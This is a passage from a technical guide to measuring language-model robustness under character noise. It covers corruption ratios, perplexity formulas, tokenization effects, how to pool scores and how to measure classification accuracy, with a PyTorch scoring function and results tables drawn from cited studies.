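The share of all characters that are eligible is the dictionary's coverage of a text. On average,

realised ratio = p × coverage

Here the coverage is 6/24, or 25%, so p = 0.5 gives 12.5% on average.

Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues (2026), in *PIXEL-KWS*, show how much the share of changed characters can vary between dictionaries. They tested keyword spotting, in which a user types a word or phrase and the system searches for it in speech. They corrupted the typed text and left the audio alone, using one dictionary of ten look-alike characters and another of eight letter-to-digit replacements. At p = 1, where the program replaces every eligible character, the look-alikes changed 67% of all characters and the digits changed 42%. In "the bridge is closed", which has 20 characters, the look-alikes changed 13 and the digits changed 9.

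At p = 0.3, the same dictionaries would change about 20% and 13% of characters. Reaching 20% with the digits would require setting p to about 0.48.

Coverage can also change which kind of noise looks worse. Arigala and colleagues measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common. One of their systems looked up each character in a fixed table. On the harder of two test sets, look-alikes raised this system's error rate by 31 percentage points at p = 1, and digits raised it by 26. For each 1% of characters changed, however, digits raised it more, by 0.63 points compared with 0.47 for look-alikes. Dividing by coverage is crude, because an error rate already close to 50% has little room to rise. On the easier test set, look-alikes did more harm by either measure.

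The denominator of the noise ratio also needs to be stated. Yang and colleagues illustrate their noise by replacing eight letters in the sentence "an apple a day keeps doctor away". That is 31% of the 26 letters, or 25% of the 32 characters including spaces.

Some kinds of noise only work on words of a minimum length, so the share of words they can corrupt depends on the language. In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) tested translation into English with two kinds of scrambling. One swapped two neighbouring characters in each selected word, which needs at least two characters. The other shuffled all the characters between the first and last, which needs at least four.

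At p = 1, swapping cut the BLEU score of Salesky and colleagues' ordinary subword model by 94% for German and 68% for Korean. Shuffling cut it by 81% for German but only 26% for Korean. The Korean drop may be smaller only because the program had less to shuffle, since, as they point out, their Korean data has fewer words of four or more characters. They left Chinese and Japanese out of both scrambling tests because most words in those languages have one or two characters.

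### Share of characters and share of words

Because of retokenization, the share of words corrupted may predict a subword model's losses better than the share of characters corrupted. Tao and colleagues found that models with very different architectures declined along nearly the same curve under word-level noise, such as dropped words, but their curves diverged under character noise.

Under independent draws, the share of words hit, 1 − (1 − p)^L, depends on the number of eligible letters L:

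| Eligible letters | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 97% |

When each character is corrupted independently with probability p, long words are the most likely to be changed. In English these are mostly nouns, verbs and names, while short words like "the" and "of" often stay intact. To corrupt a share w of the words with L letters, a tester can set p = 1 − (1 − w)^(1/L). For example, corrupting 10% of five-letter words takes a p of only about 0.021.

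Many studies apply the ratio to words instead, and some apply it twice. The following table shows what p = 0.2 means under three rules, for a text made up entirely of five-letter words with full coverage:

| Rule | Words changed | Letters edited |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each letter with probability p | 67% | 20% |
| Select words with probability p, then replace their letters with probability p | 13% | 4% |
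| Select words with probability p, then make one edit in each | 20% | 4% |

The visual noise in Zéroe first selects words, then letters within those words. Eger and Benz use the same probability p for both steps, so the share of characters changed is about p². Their levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 change about 4%, 25% and 64% of characters.

Even these figures are slightly too high. The program goes through the words in random order and stops when it has attacked a share p of them or has run out of words, so it sometimes attacks too few. In a ten-word sentence at p = 0.5, it attacks 4.4 words on average instead of 5.

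RoBERTa's loss of more than 40 points at Zéroe's lowest visual noise level therefore came from changing only about 4% of the characters. VIPER at the same p would change up to 20%, so plotting both curves on the same p axis would be seriously misleading.

El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, made one edit per selected word. Their model is a version of BERT that builds its representation of each word from the characters. On pairs of clinical sentences, it scored less than one point above BERT on clean text and about five points above it when 40% of words were edited. If words average five letters, that noise level changes only about 8% of characters. Medical terms tend to be longer, so the character rate was probably lower.

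Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, multiply the ratio by the number of words, round the result, and insert that many typos. They weight each word by the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is three times as likely to get a typo as a one-letter word. After each typo they halve the word's weight but can still pick it again, so the share of words with typos can be lower than the stated ratio.

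Even a careful description can leave the corruption rule hard to reconstruct. Salesky and colleagues describe p as the probability of corrupting a token, but in their French sample of letter-to-digit noise at p = 0.1, 6 of the 21 words contain a replacement. One of these, "pui5s3" for "puisse", keeps its i and one s even though the program replaced those letters elsewhere. That looks more like a separate draw for each letter, which a published log would confirm or rule out.

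### Choosing the ratios

Testing at a single corruption ratio can mislead because the ranking of models can change as the ratio rises. On LAMBADA with 5% of letters replaced, Tai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 7.1% for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 6.0% for PIXAR. With 10% replaced, GPT-2 scored 2.4% and PIXAR 4.4%. On bAbI, the order changed between 10% and 20%.

An average over the noise ratios can be misleading because it depends on which levels are tested. On LAMBADA, PIXAR was ahead at five of the seven noisy levels, yet GPT-2 had the higher average, 3.5% against 3.3%, because its lead at 1% noise was so large. A different choice of levels could reverse the result. It is better to report each model's whole curve and say where the curves cross.

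Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, give another reason for testing several noise levels. Psychologists disagree about how much character noise people can tolerate, so any single level might be one at which human readers also fail. Nguyen and Chen varied the number of corrupted words from zero to seven.

Most of the noise levels should lie in the range where performance is falling. Yang and colleagues tested levels from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The perplexity of their token-based model on LAMBADA rose 69-fold between 0 and 0.1, but only about fourfold over the remaining four steps. Most of the proportional increase therefore happened below the lowest noise level they tested. A grid such as 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would show it in more detail with little extra work. The clean text should go through the same script at p = 0 to reveal any changes the script makes by accident.

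### Nested corruption

A tester can corrupt the text afresh at each ratio or use nested corruption, which keeps the changes from lower ratios and adds more. In the worked example, the second o changes at p = 0.1 and stays changed at 0.3 and 0.5. The function above produces nested corruption if the seed stays the same, because it draws each letter's random number and replacement before it uses p.

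Nguyen and Chen used a nested design to measure how well their text-cleaning program restored noisy input. They made ten copies of each sentence, each noisier than the one before.

Nesting makes individual sentences easier to track across noise levels. If a model labels a review correctly at p = 0.1 and wrongly at 0.2, the log shows which replacements were added in between. Nesting also removes some of the random variation from the curve, since the corruption never becomes lighter as p rises. But an unlucky early replacement, for example in the one word that decides a review's label, affects every later level too. The points on the curve are therefore not independent, and a smooth curve from a single draw can look more certain than it is. Repeating the whole nested series with new seeds addresses this problem.

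### Repeated draws

The number of draws needed depends on the size of the test set. Suppose a model answers sentence i correctly in a share qᵢ of all its possible corruptions. With N sentences, the accuracy from a single draw has a variance of

[q₁(1 − q₁) + … + q_N(1 − q_N)] / N²

Each term in the brackets is at most 0.25, so the variance is at most 0.25/N. The standard deviation is therefore at most 0.7 percentage points for LAMBADA's 5,153 test passages and at most 2.2 points for a test set of 500 sentences. Averaging R independent draws divides the standard deviation by √R, so five draws would reduce 2.2 points to 1.

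This captures only the variation caused by random noise. El Boukkouri and colleagues trained each model on each task ten times with different random seeds, which measures how much results vary between training runs. A study of noise may need both kinds of repetition and should report them separately.

### The same corrupted files for every model

All models should be tested on the same corrupted text, since otherwise one may get easier examples by chance. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares models trained with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Its test set has four kinds of typo at five levels of severity. The script corrupts the raw text before tokenization and the files then stay fixed, so every model gets the same examples.

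Corrupting the raw text matters most when the models being compared have different tokenizers. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) selects eligible tokens rather than characters or words, and varies the probability of corruption, p. This works for that study because it compares typos with other changes to the input of the same model. In a comparison between models, however, a model whose tokenizer splits the text into more tokens would have more places for typos, and so would receive noisier text at the same p.

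The files are also worth publishing. They are small, and with them other testers don't need to reproduce the dictionary, the selection rule and the random number generator.

### What to leave clean

Usually only the text that the model has to understand should be noisy. Zhao and colleagues insert typos into the benchmark questions but not into the instructions. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* also leaves the answer-format markers unchanged. In programming tasks, it corrupts only the docstring, the part of the program that describes the task in words. A typo in the code itself could break the program, and a lower score would then not measure how well the model reads noisy instructions.

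Because a changed number can change the correct answer, Zhao and colleagues also exclude numbers, whether written as digits or as words.

Names can cause the same problem. Nguyen and Chen give the example "Tom testified against John. Tom refused to turn on his friend." These sentences contradict each other, but not if a typo changes the second "Tom" to "Tim". The label is still "contradiction", so a model that classifies the noisy text correctly is marked wrong. Using look-alike characters avoids this as long as readers still recognise the original name.

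Testers normally add noise only to the input, not to the expected answer. In PIXAR's test on LAMBADA, the noise affects the passage, and the model must supply the correctly spelled last word. If the noise has put a foreign letter in an earlier occurrence of that word, a model that copies the corrupted spelling gets no credit. Testers can keep these earlier occurrences free of noise, but scores with and without this protection are not comparable because they measure different abilities.

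Worked examples in the prompt raise a similar question. For bAbI, Tai and colleagues put four solved questions before the real one and say they apply noise to the letters of the prompt. If that includes the sample answers, the model sees misspelled answers but has to give a correctly spelled one.

For classifiers, the tester must also decide whether to corrupt the training data. With clean training data, the test measures how well a model handles noise it was not trained on. El Boukkouri and colleagues tested models trained on clean text and on misspelled text. Both of their models were more robust after training on misspelled text, and CharacterBERT kept its advantage.

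## Computing perplexity on corrupted text

A tester can compute perplexity under noise by scoring the corrupted text itself, or by giving the model corrupted text and scoring a clean continuation, such as the last word of a LAMBADA passage. Papers call both results perplexity, but they measure different things, and perplexity on the corrupted text can improve while the model's output gets worse.

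### Two targets and two formulas

Suppose the tokenizer cuts a corrupted text into M tokens, t′₁ to t′_M. The perplexity of the corrupted text is

text perplexity = exp[−(1/M) Σ ln P(t′ᵢ | t′₁ … t′ᵢ₋₁)]

Now suppose the model reads a corrupted context c′ and the tester scores a clean target of m tokens, y₁ to y_m. The perplexity of the target is

target perplexity = exp[−(1/m) Σ ln P(yᵢ | c′, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

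In the LAMBADA passage about the camera, the first formula might score the model on "thê câmera", while the second scores it only on "camera".

Text perplexity measures how well the model predicts noisy spelling. Even a perfect reader scores worse when noise is added, because nobody can know which letter the program will replace next. Target perplexity measures how much useful information the model still gets from the noisy context. This is usually what people mean by robustness, so target perplexity is the better default. Text perplexity makes sense if the model is used to judge the text itself, for example in a filter that flags disguised words.

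The two formulas also divide by different token counts. The number of target tokens m is the same at every noise ratio because the target is always clean, but the number of text tokens M changes with the noise because the corrupted text is retokenized. This change in M causes most of the problems described in this section.

A paper should state which formula it used. The phrase "token-level perplexity", which Yang and colleagues use for their noisy LAMBADA sentences, fits either.

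Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe lm-eval, a widely used testing library that treats the two calculations as separate types of request. The following function can do both. It returns a total NLL and a token count, and leaves the division for later:

```python
import torch

def score(model, tokenizer, context, target, start_id):
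    c = [start_id] + tokenizer.encode(context, add_special_tokens=False)
    y = tokenizer.encode(target, add_special_tokens=False)
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(torch.tensor([c + y])).logits[0].float()
    logp = logits.log_softmax(-1)
    total = -sum(logp[len(c) + i - 1, t].item() for i, t in enumerate(y))
    return total, len(y)
```

For text perplexity, the context is an empty string and the target is the corrupted text. For target perplexity, the context is the corrupted passage and the target is the clean last word. The token numbered start_id marks the beginning of a text, so that the first real token also has a token before it.

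Most tokenizers store common words with the preceding space attached, so the space before the last word belongs to the target (" camera"). Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenizing the context and target separately can give different tokens from tokenizing the whole text at once. Comparing the two results on a few passages will show whether this happens.

A target word may also consist of several tokens. Suppose a model gives a name the probability 1/100. The perplexity is 100 if the name is one token but 10 if it is two, because the average NLL per token is halved, even though the model predicted the name equally well. For LAMBADA, dividing the total NLL by the number of target words is therefore clearer than dividing it by the number of target tokens.

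Tao and colleagues avoid choosing a target by comparing the model's next-token probabilities after the clean text with those after the noisy text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they do not overlap. With 10% of characters corrupted, it averaged 0.30 across a panel of language models. The divergence measures how much a prediction changed, but not whether it was good to begin with, so a model that ignored its input would get a perfect score. Computing it also requires the full list of next-token probabilities, which most commercial models do not provide.

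### The cost of the noise itself

We can calculate how much of the loss on corrupted text comes from the noise alone. Suppose a program replaces each eligible letter independently with probability p, choosing among K equally likely replacements. An ideal model given p, the dictionary and the clean letter would assign a probability of 1 − p to the unchanged letter and p/K to each replacement.

For p = 0.1 and K = 20, an unchanged letter then costs log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, and a replaced letter costs log₂(20/0.1) = 7.64 bits. One letter in ten is replaced, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 7.64, or about 0.90 bits. In general, the cost per eligible letter is

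h(p) + p log₂ K

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether the program replaced the letter. The second term is the uncertainty about which replacement it chose.

| p | K = 1 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 1.59 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 2.18 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 3.16 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits | 4.32 bits |

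If each letter has only one replacement, the perplexity added by the noise peaks at p = 0.5 and returns to zero at p = 1, where the text is written in a different alphabet. Dictionary size therefore affects perplexity even if a larger dictionary makes the text no harder to read.

The calculation assumes that readers can recover the clean text from the noisy text. Under that assumption,

entropy of noisy text = entropy of clean text + n[h(p) + p log₂ K]

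where n is the number of eligible letters and entropy is the lowest average total loss, in bits, that any model can reach. If the noise can turn "cat" into "bat", the assumption fails. A reader who sees "bat" can't tell whether the program changed anything, and the remaining uncertainty about the clean text has to be subtracted from the right-hand side. The formula then overstates the cost.

This bounds the perplexity that an ideal model can reach, but it doesn't set a minimum increase for every model. The perplexity of a model that predicts uniformly, for example, does not rise at all. More generally, a model that predicts clean text badly is already far above the minimum, and noise can raise its loss by less than it raises the minimum loss. The bound is also an average over many texts and noise draws, so the result for a single draw can fall below it.

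Converting the added bits into a perplexity again requires choosing whether to divide by the number of clean or noisy tokens. Suppose an ideal model has a perplexity of 20 on clean text, or 4.32 bits per token, and each clean token contains four eligible letters. At p = 0.1 and K = 20, the noise adds 4 × 0.90 = 3.60 bits, for a total of 7.93 bits per clean token. Dividing by the number of clean tokens gives a perplexity of about 243, which is 12 times the perplexity on clean text. If the noise doubles the number of tokens, dividing by the number of noisy tokens gives 3.96 bits per token and a perplexity of about 16, so the same model appears to do slightly better on the noisy text than on the clean text.

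None of this affects the perplexity of a clean target. If the noisy context still contains all the information in the clean one, an ideal model would predict the last word equally well from either, so its perplexity would stay flat as noise increases. Any rise on legible text then comes from a weakness in the model, which is the strongest argument for using clean targets.

### A perplexity that falls as the noise rises

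Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, provide a clear example of text perplexity moving in the wrong direction. They took 300 sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and corrupted them in six ways:

- **Characters:** replace each character, with a given probability, by a random digit, letter or common punctuation mark.
- **Typos:** replace characters by neighbours on the keyboard.
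- **Tokens:** replace tokens by random ones from the model's vocabulary.
- **Words:** replace words by random alphabetic entries from the vocabulary.
- **Synonyms:** replace words by synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings.
- **Shuffling:** put the tokens in one stretch of the text in random order.

They measured the NLL and what they call output divergence. The model continues both the clean text and the corrupted text, and the divergence is the edit distance between the two continuations divided by the length of the longer one, so 0 means they are identical. Their NLL formula conditions each token on the earlier tokens of the same sequence, so the NLL is computed on the corrupted text rather than on a clean target.

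On clean text, the smallest GPT-2 model had an NLL of 3.917. Under noise, it scored as follows:

| Corruption | NLL at 5% | NLL at 30% | NLL at 50% | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | Divergence at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 6.096 | 7.213 | 6.732 | 0.544 | 0.883 | 0.932 |
| Typos | 5.908 | 7.194 | 6.963 | 0.514 | 0.796 | 0.852 |
| Tokens | 4.806 | 8.569 | 10.238 | 0.179 | 0.577 | 0.669 |
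| Words | 4.674 | 7.376 | 8.561 | 0.205 | 0.569 | 0.661 |
| Synonyms | 4.212 | 5.427 | 6.069 | 0.130 | 0.421 | 0.543 |
| Shuffling | 4.372 | 6.016 | 6.929 | 0.111 | 0.387 | 0.507 |

With random characters, perplexity rises from about 50 on clean text to 444 and then to 1,357 at 30% noise, but falls to 839 at 50%. With keyboard typos, it falls from about 1,331 at 30% to 1,057 at 50%. In both cases, the model's output at 50% is even further from what it wrote after clean text, so the drop in perplexity is misleading if read as an improvement.

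Chance does not plausibly explain the 0.48 fall in average NLL. The NLL for random characters had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sequences, so with 300 sequences the standard error of each average is only about 0.012.

A good deal of the steep rise at 5% was unavoidable because the noise itself adds entropy. If the replacement set has about 70 characters, the formula gives 0.59 bits per character. At an assumed 4.5 characters per token, that adds about 1.9 nats per clean token to even an ideal model's loss. GPT-2's NLL rose by 2.2 nats per noisy token. The noisy text almost certainly has more tokens, so the rise per clean token was larger.

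Chan and colleagues also tested three larger GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. To compare the families, they subtracted each family's clean NLL, but they warn that different tokenizers make this comparison unreliable. With 50% random characters, NLL rose by 0.96 less for the GPT-2 models than for the Qwen models, which makes GPT-2 look more robust, but the GPT-2 models were slightly worse by output divergence, by 0.03.

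Judging by the same figures, the fall may not be limited to GPT-2. Between 30% and 50% random characters, the GPT-2 family's lead over Qwen grew by 0.27. If all four GPT-2 models fell by about 0.48, as the smallest did, the Qwen models must have fallen by about 0.2.

A final experiment compared random tokens with tokens chosen to worsen the model's predictions. At each randomly selected position, a program used the model's gradients to shortlist 50 harmful replacements and kept the one that raised the loss most. With 30% of tokens eligible for replacement, GPT-2's NLL reached 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens at the same positions. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary would score 10.82, so only the chosen tokens made the model perform worse than guessing.

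### Why the average can fall

The paper doesn't explain why the NLL falls, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that heavy noise breaks the text into many very short tokens, each of which has a lower NLL than a surprising word fragment.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, write the total loss as the number of tokens times the average loss per token. If the number of tokens grows faster than the total loss, the average falls. Here is an illustration with invented numbers for one long word:

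| Noise | Tokens | Average NLL | Total NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Light | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Heavy | 11 | 5 | 55 |

The heavily corrupted word is by far the hardest to predict, but it has a lower perplexity than the lightly corrupted word (exp(5) = 148 versus exp(8) = 2,981).

The token count first rises because the tokenizer splits a corrupted word into several tokens instead of one. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), for example, "development" with an extra f becomes "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". "Elf" is unlikely to follow "dev", so a model assigns these fragments low probability. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that the token count keeps growing as they corrupt more words.

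With still more noise, few recognisable fragments remain and most tokens are single characters from a small set. If a model adapted to this text by assigning equal probability to each of 70 characters, its loss would be ln 70 = 4.25 nats per character, for a perplexity of 70. That is close to GPT-2's perplexity on clean text and far below its peak of 1,357. So for a model that adapts to its context, the curve for random characters has to come down eventually.

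GPT-2's average loss per token fell from 7.213 to 6.732 between 30% and 50% noise, so an increase of just over 7% in the number of tokens would be enough to raise the total loss on the same text. The random-token results also suggest that a growing token count could explain the fall, since that corruption leaves the number of tokens unchanged and the NLL rises at every step. The comparison isn't clean, though, because a random token from a vocabulary of 50,257 is also much harder to predict than a random character.

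*TokEval* (2026) offers indirect support from a comparison of tokenizers. Cutting text into more pieces was associated with a higher loss per byte on languages the models had been trained on, but with a lower one on a larger set made up mostly of languages missing from the training data (a correlation of −0.57). Because the loss is measured per byte, dividing by more tokens doesn't explain the lower figure. Models seem to predict unfamiliar text better when it is cut into small pieces. Heavily corrupted English may resemble an unknown language in this way, but *TokEval* did not test that.

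A second cause may be that models adapt to the noise in the preceding text. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in a text at random, on the hypothesis that larger models might do worse on the result. Larger models still had lower perplexity than smaller ones, even when every token was random. The paper attributes this to larger models being better at following the statistics of the preceding text, even when it is pure noise. A text that is half noise gives a model more evidence of what the noise looks like than a text with only a little, so each replaced character could add less to the perplexity, regardless of how the tokenizer splits the text.

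GPT-2's output kept diverging as its perplexity fell, so there is no sign that it started reading letter by letter or was reading any better. Something like that switch can happen in other models. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) inserted spaces inside words and asked models to find lines missing from a copy of a document. Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst at intermediate levels and partly recovered when spaces separated all the letters. The hypothesis is that these models can process whole words or single characters but struggle with a mixture. That experiment differs from random replacement, which destroys letters, because it kept every letter of the original.

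Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, separated the effect of short tokens from that of lost letters by giving models clean school maths problems with every character as its own token. Qwen3-32B scored 93.0%, compared with 95.6% for normal tokens, but the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%. Fragmentation alone can therefore seriously harm a small model. Zhu and colleagues found a similar link with typos. The more a question had been fragmented, the more likely a model was to get it wrong after answering the clean version correctly, even after they controlled for the change in token count. So fragmentation can make answers worse while lowering the average NLL.

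A tester can check the explanation by recording the token count and the total NLL at each noise ratio. If the total rises while the average falls, perplexity is falling because the token count has grown. It is then more informative to divide the total by a quantity that the noise does not change. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) divides by the number of words, which works as long as the noise does not affect spaces. Dividing by the number of characters works for any noise that replaces characters one for one. Dividing by bytes is more common but needs care, because look-alike characters often take more bytes than the letters they replace.

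### Unknown tokens and byte fallback

The replacements in Chan and colleagues' experiment are all ordinary keyboard characters, which both tokenizers can encode directly. With look-alike characters, perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer handles characters outside its vocabulary.

Take "doctör" again, with "doct" and "r" as ordinary tokens and ö as either one unknown token or two bytes. The NLLs here are invented:

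| | Unknown token | Byte fallback |
|---|---|---|
| doct | 7 | 7 |
| ö | 1 | 5 + 2 |
| r | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 18 |
| Average per token | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 90 |

The unknown token adds little to the loss because the model only has to predict that some unknown character comes next, not which one. If there were 20 equally likely candidates, predicting the right one would add another ln 20, or about 3 nats, but the perplexity leaves this out. In a heavily corrupted text, the unknown token may be the most common token, and a model trained to expect it will give it a high probability. If the whole text turned into unknown tokens, the perplexity could approach 1 even though the model could not tell any of the original characters apart.

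Unknown tokens can also raise perplexity. If the training data contained hardly any of them, the model may give the placeholder a tiny probability every time. Some scripts exclude unknown tokens from the average, which is worse, because the score then covers only the text that survived the noise. A tokenizer that silently drops strange characters has the same effect.

With byte fallback, the score covers the whole character, but the average includes some tokens that are much easier to predict than others. The first byte of ö is hard to predict in an English word, but the second is much easier because UTF-8 allows only 64 values in that position. A model that spreads its probability evenly over those values has a loss of 4.16 nats on that byte. If the dictionary's replacements come from one small part of Unicode, there are even fewer likely values. Each of these easy bytes adds little to the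 total loss but one to the token count, which lowers the average. Characters that take three bytes, such as ᵗ, add two such tokens.

This only helps a model that has learned to predict bytes. These tokens rarely appear in training data that is almost entirely English. If a model trained on such data gives each byte a probability of one in a million, each byte adds 13.8 nats to the total loss, and moderate noise can push the perplexity into the tens of thousands. The same dictionary can therefore produce a misleadingly low perplexity for one model and a very high one for another, depending on their training data.

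Splitting the total NLL into ordinary tokens, byte tokens and unknown tokens shows which of these effects is present. Using clean targets mostly avoids the issue because the scored tokens are ordinary ones, although strange characters still make the context harder to read.

### Pooling sentences

There are several ways to compute a single perplexity for a test set of many sentences. The standard method, which Biderman and colleagues give as their definition, adds up the NLLs of all tokens in all sentences, divides by the total number of tokens and then takes the exponential. Some scripts instead compute a perplexity for each sentence and average those.

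Under noise, pooling NLLs and averaging per-sentence perplexities can give very different results. Suppose two equally long sentences have average NLLs of 4 and 10 nats per token. Pooling gives an average NLL of 7, so the perplexity is exp(7), or about 1,097. The sentences' separate perplexities are about 55 and 22,026, and their average is about 11,040, roughly ten times the pooled result.

Averaging sentence perplexities takes an arithmetic mean of geometric means, so the worst sentences dominate. The result is never lower than the exponential of the average NLL. If the sentences' NLLs are normally distributed with standard deviation s, it is higher by a factor of exp(s²/2). For s = 0.2, as in Chan and colleagues' long sequences, the increase is only 2%, but the factor is 1.6 for s = 1, 7.4 for s = 2 and 90 for s = 3. The NLLs of short sentences with a few unlucky replacements can easily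 vary that much.

Sentence length matters as well. Suppose the sentence at 10 nats has 10 tokens and the one at 4 nats has 90:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Pool all tokens, then take the exponential | 99 |
| Average the two sentences' NLLs, then take the exponential | 1,097 |
| Average the two sentences' perplexities | 11,040 |

The first method weights all tokens equally, and the second weights all sentences equally. Either is defensible if the paper specifies which one it uses. A drawback of pooling is that a sentence gains weight when noise breaks it into more tokens, so the relative weights of the sentences change with the noise ratio. Weighting each sentence by its clean token count keeps them fixed.

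When the noise is drawn several times, averaging the NLLs over the draws and taking the exponential once prevents a single bad draw from determining the result. Saving the total NLL and token count for every sentence, which the function above returns, lets anyone recompute the score by another method.

Perplexity can come out infinite if a script computes probabilities first and then takes their logarithms, because a very small probability may round to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens once a token's NLL exceeds about 17 nats, and such tokens turn up in corrupted text. Computing the logarithms directly, in 32-bit precision, avoids the error.

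### Context length and short sentences

Tokens near the beginning of a text are harder to predict because the model has little context. Biderman and colleagues call this the "early token curse". It also affects later parts of long documents. A model can only read a limited number of tokens at once, so evaluators usually split long documents into separate windows, as lm-eval does, and the model starts each window without the earlier text. In their example, a document of 4,500 tokens needs three windows of up to 2,048 tokens.

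If noise doubles the number of tokens, the same document needs five windows. The model starts without context five times, and each full window covers only half as much text. Part of the rise in perplexity therefore comes from lost context, not from the noise itself. Overlapping the windows and scoring only the new tokens in each one reduces this problem but takes more computing time. With 2,048-token windows that move forward 512 tokens at a time, the model does about four times the work. A simpler way is to cut the clean text beforehand into passages short enough to fit into a single window at the highest noise ratio.

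LAMBADA passages are short enough to fit into almost any context window. If a script must shorten a noisy passage, it should cut from the beginning, since cutting from the end would remove the target or the words just before it.

Short sentences, such as those in SST-2, consist largely of early tokens. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, that punctuation can change the result considerably, and that repeated passages lower it. Perplexities on SST-2 and LAMBADA are therefore not comparable even without noise. Small decisions also affect the result more in short sentences. In a five-token sentence, scoring or skipping the first token changes a fifth of the data.

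A single error can dominate a short sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for three of them:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Reversing the meaning raised the perplexity much less than one extra letter did. If the sentence has four tokens and the typo adds a fifth, the typo increased the total NLL by about 15 nats. Adding the same 15 nats and one extra token to a 75-token passage with the same average NLL before corruption would raise its perplexity only from 137 to about 156, because the increase is averaged over more tokens.

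For short sentences, it is therefore better to compare each one with its own clean version. Subtracting the clean total NLL from the noisy total gives the extra loss for that sentence, and dividing the sum of these differences by the number of replaced letters gives the average extra loss per replacement. This removes most of the variation in how hard the clean sentences were to predict. The average still includes the entropy of the noise itself, which is about 9 bits, or 6.2 nats, per replaced letter for p = 0.1 and K = 20.

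## Measuring classification accuracy under noise

Accuracy is easier to compare across models than perplexity. A film review is positive or negative however a tokenizer splits it, so a correct label counts the same for every model. But accuracy is coarser, because a model's confidence can fall a lot before any of its predicted labels change.

### The procedure

1. Fine-tune the model on clean labelled text, meaning continue its training on examples of the task, or write a prompt that describes the task.
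2. Make every remaining choice on clean development data, including the learning rate, the wording of the prompt and the checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training).
3. Run the chosen model, unchanged, on the clean test sentences and on the corrupted files for each noise ratio.
4. Save the predicted label for every sentence, with the probability of each label.

Choosing the checkpoint on noisy text would favour one that happens to perform well on that noise. The test would then no longer measure how the model handles noise it was not prepared for.

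A tester who uses the SST-2 development set to choose the checkpoint needs other labelled sentences for the final test. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) recovered the labels of all 1,821 test sentences from the public five-class treebank by counting the two lowest classes as negative and the two highest as positive. The same rule reproduced all 872 development labels.

When a prompted model answers multiple-choice questions, the evaluation script often picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Altıntaş and colleagues divide each option's log-probability by its length in bytes so that long options are not at a disadvantage. Look-alike characters in the options change those lengths and can change which option is picked. Leaving the options clean avoids this.

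### Training on noisy text

If the training text contains noise, the test measures how well the model has learned to cope with that noise. Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested it on sentences with punctuation marks inserted inside words:

| Training text | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
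| Clean | 90.4% | 34.7% |
| Other kinds of noise | 88.9% | 61.1% |
| The same kind of noise | 88.3% | 80.8% |

Random guessing scores about 33%, so the model trained on clean text performed close to chance. The middle row is the most relevant to a product that will encounter unfamiliar noise. Eger and Benz call the last row an unrealistic upper bound because the defender would have to know the attack in advance.

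### Freezing the model's body

A tester can also freeze the pretrained layers and train only a small classifier on their output. The result then depends on how much task-relevant information those layers already make available. Tang and colleagues compared this with full fine-tuning for BERT and PIXEL. PIXEL is a pixel-based model that learned from rendered English text by filling in hidden parts of the image. These are their accuracies on SST-2's development set:

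| Model | Random starting weights | Frozen body | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.8% | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| PIXEL | 54.0% | 66.7% | 85.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored 6.2 points higher than training with a frozen body for BERT and 19.2 points higher for PIXEL. Tang and colleagues conclude that PIXEL's pretrained layers make task-relevant information less accessible. The training recipes differed between the models, and each number comes from a single random seed, but the gap is large.

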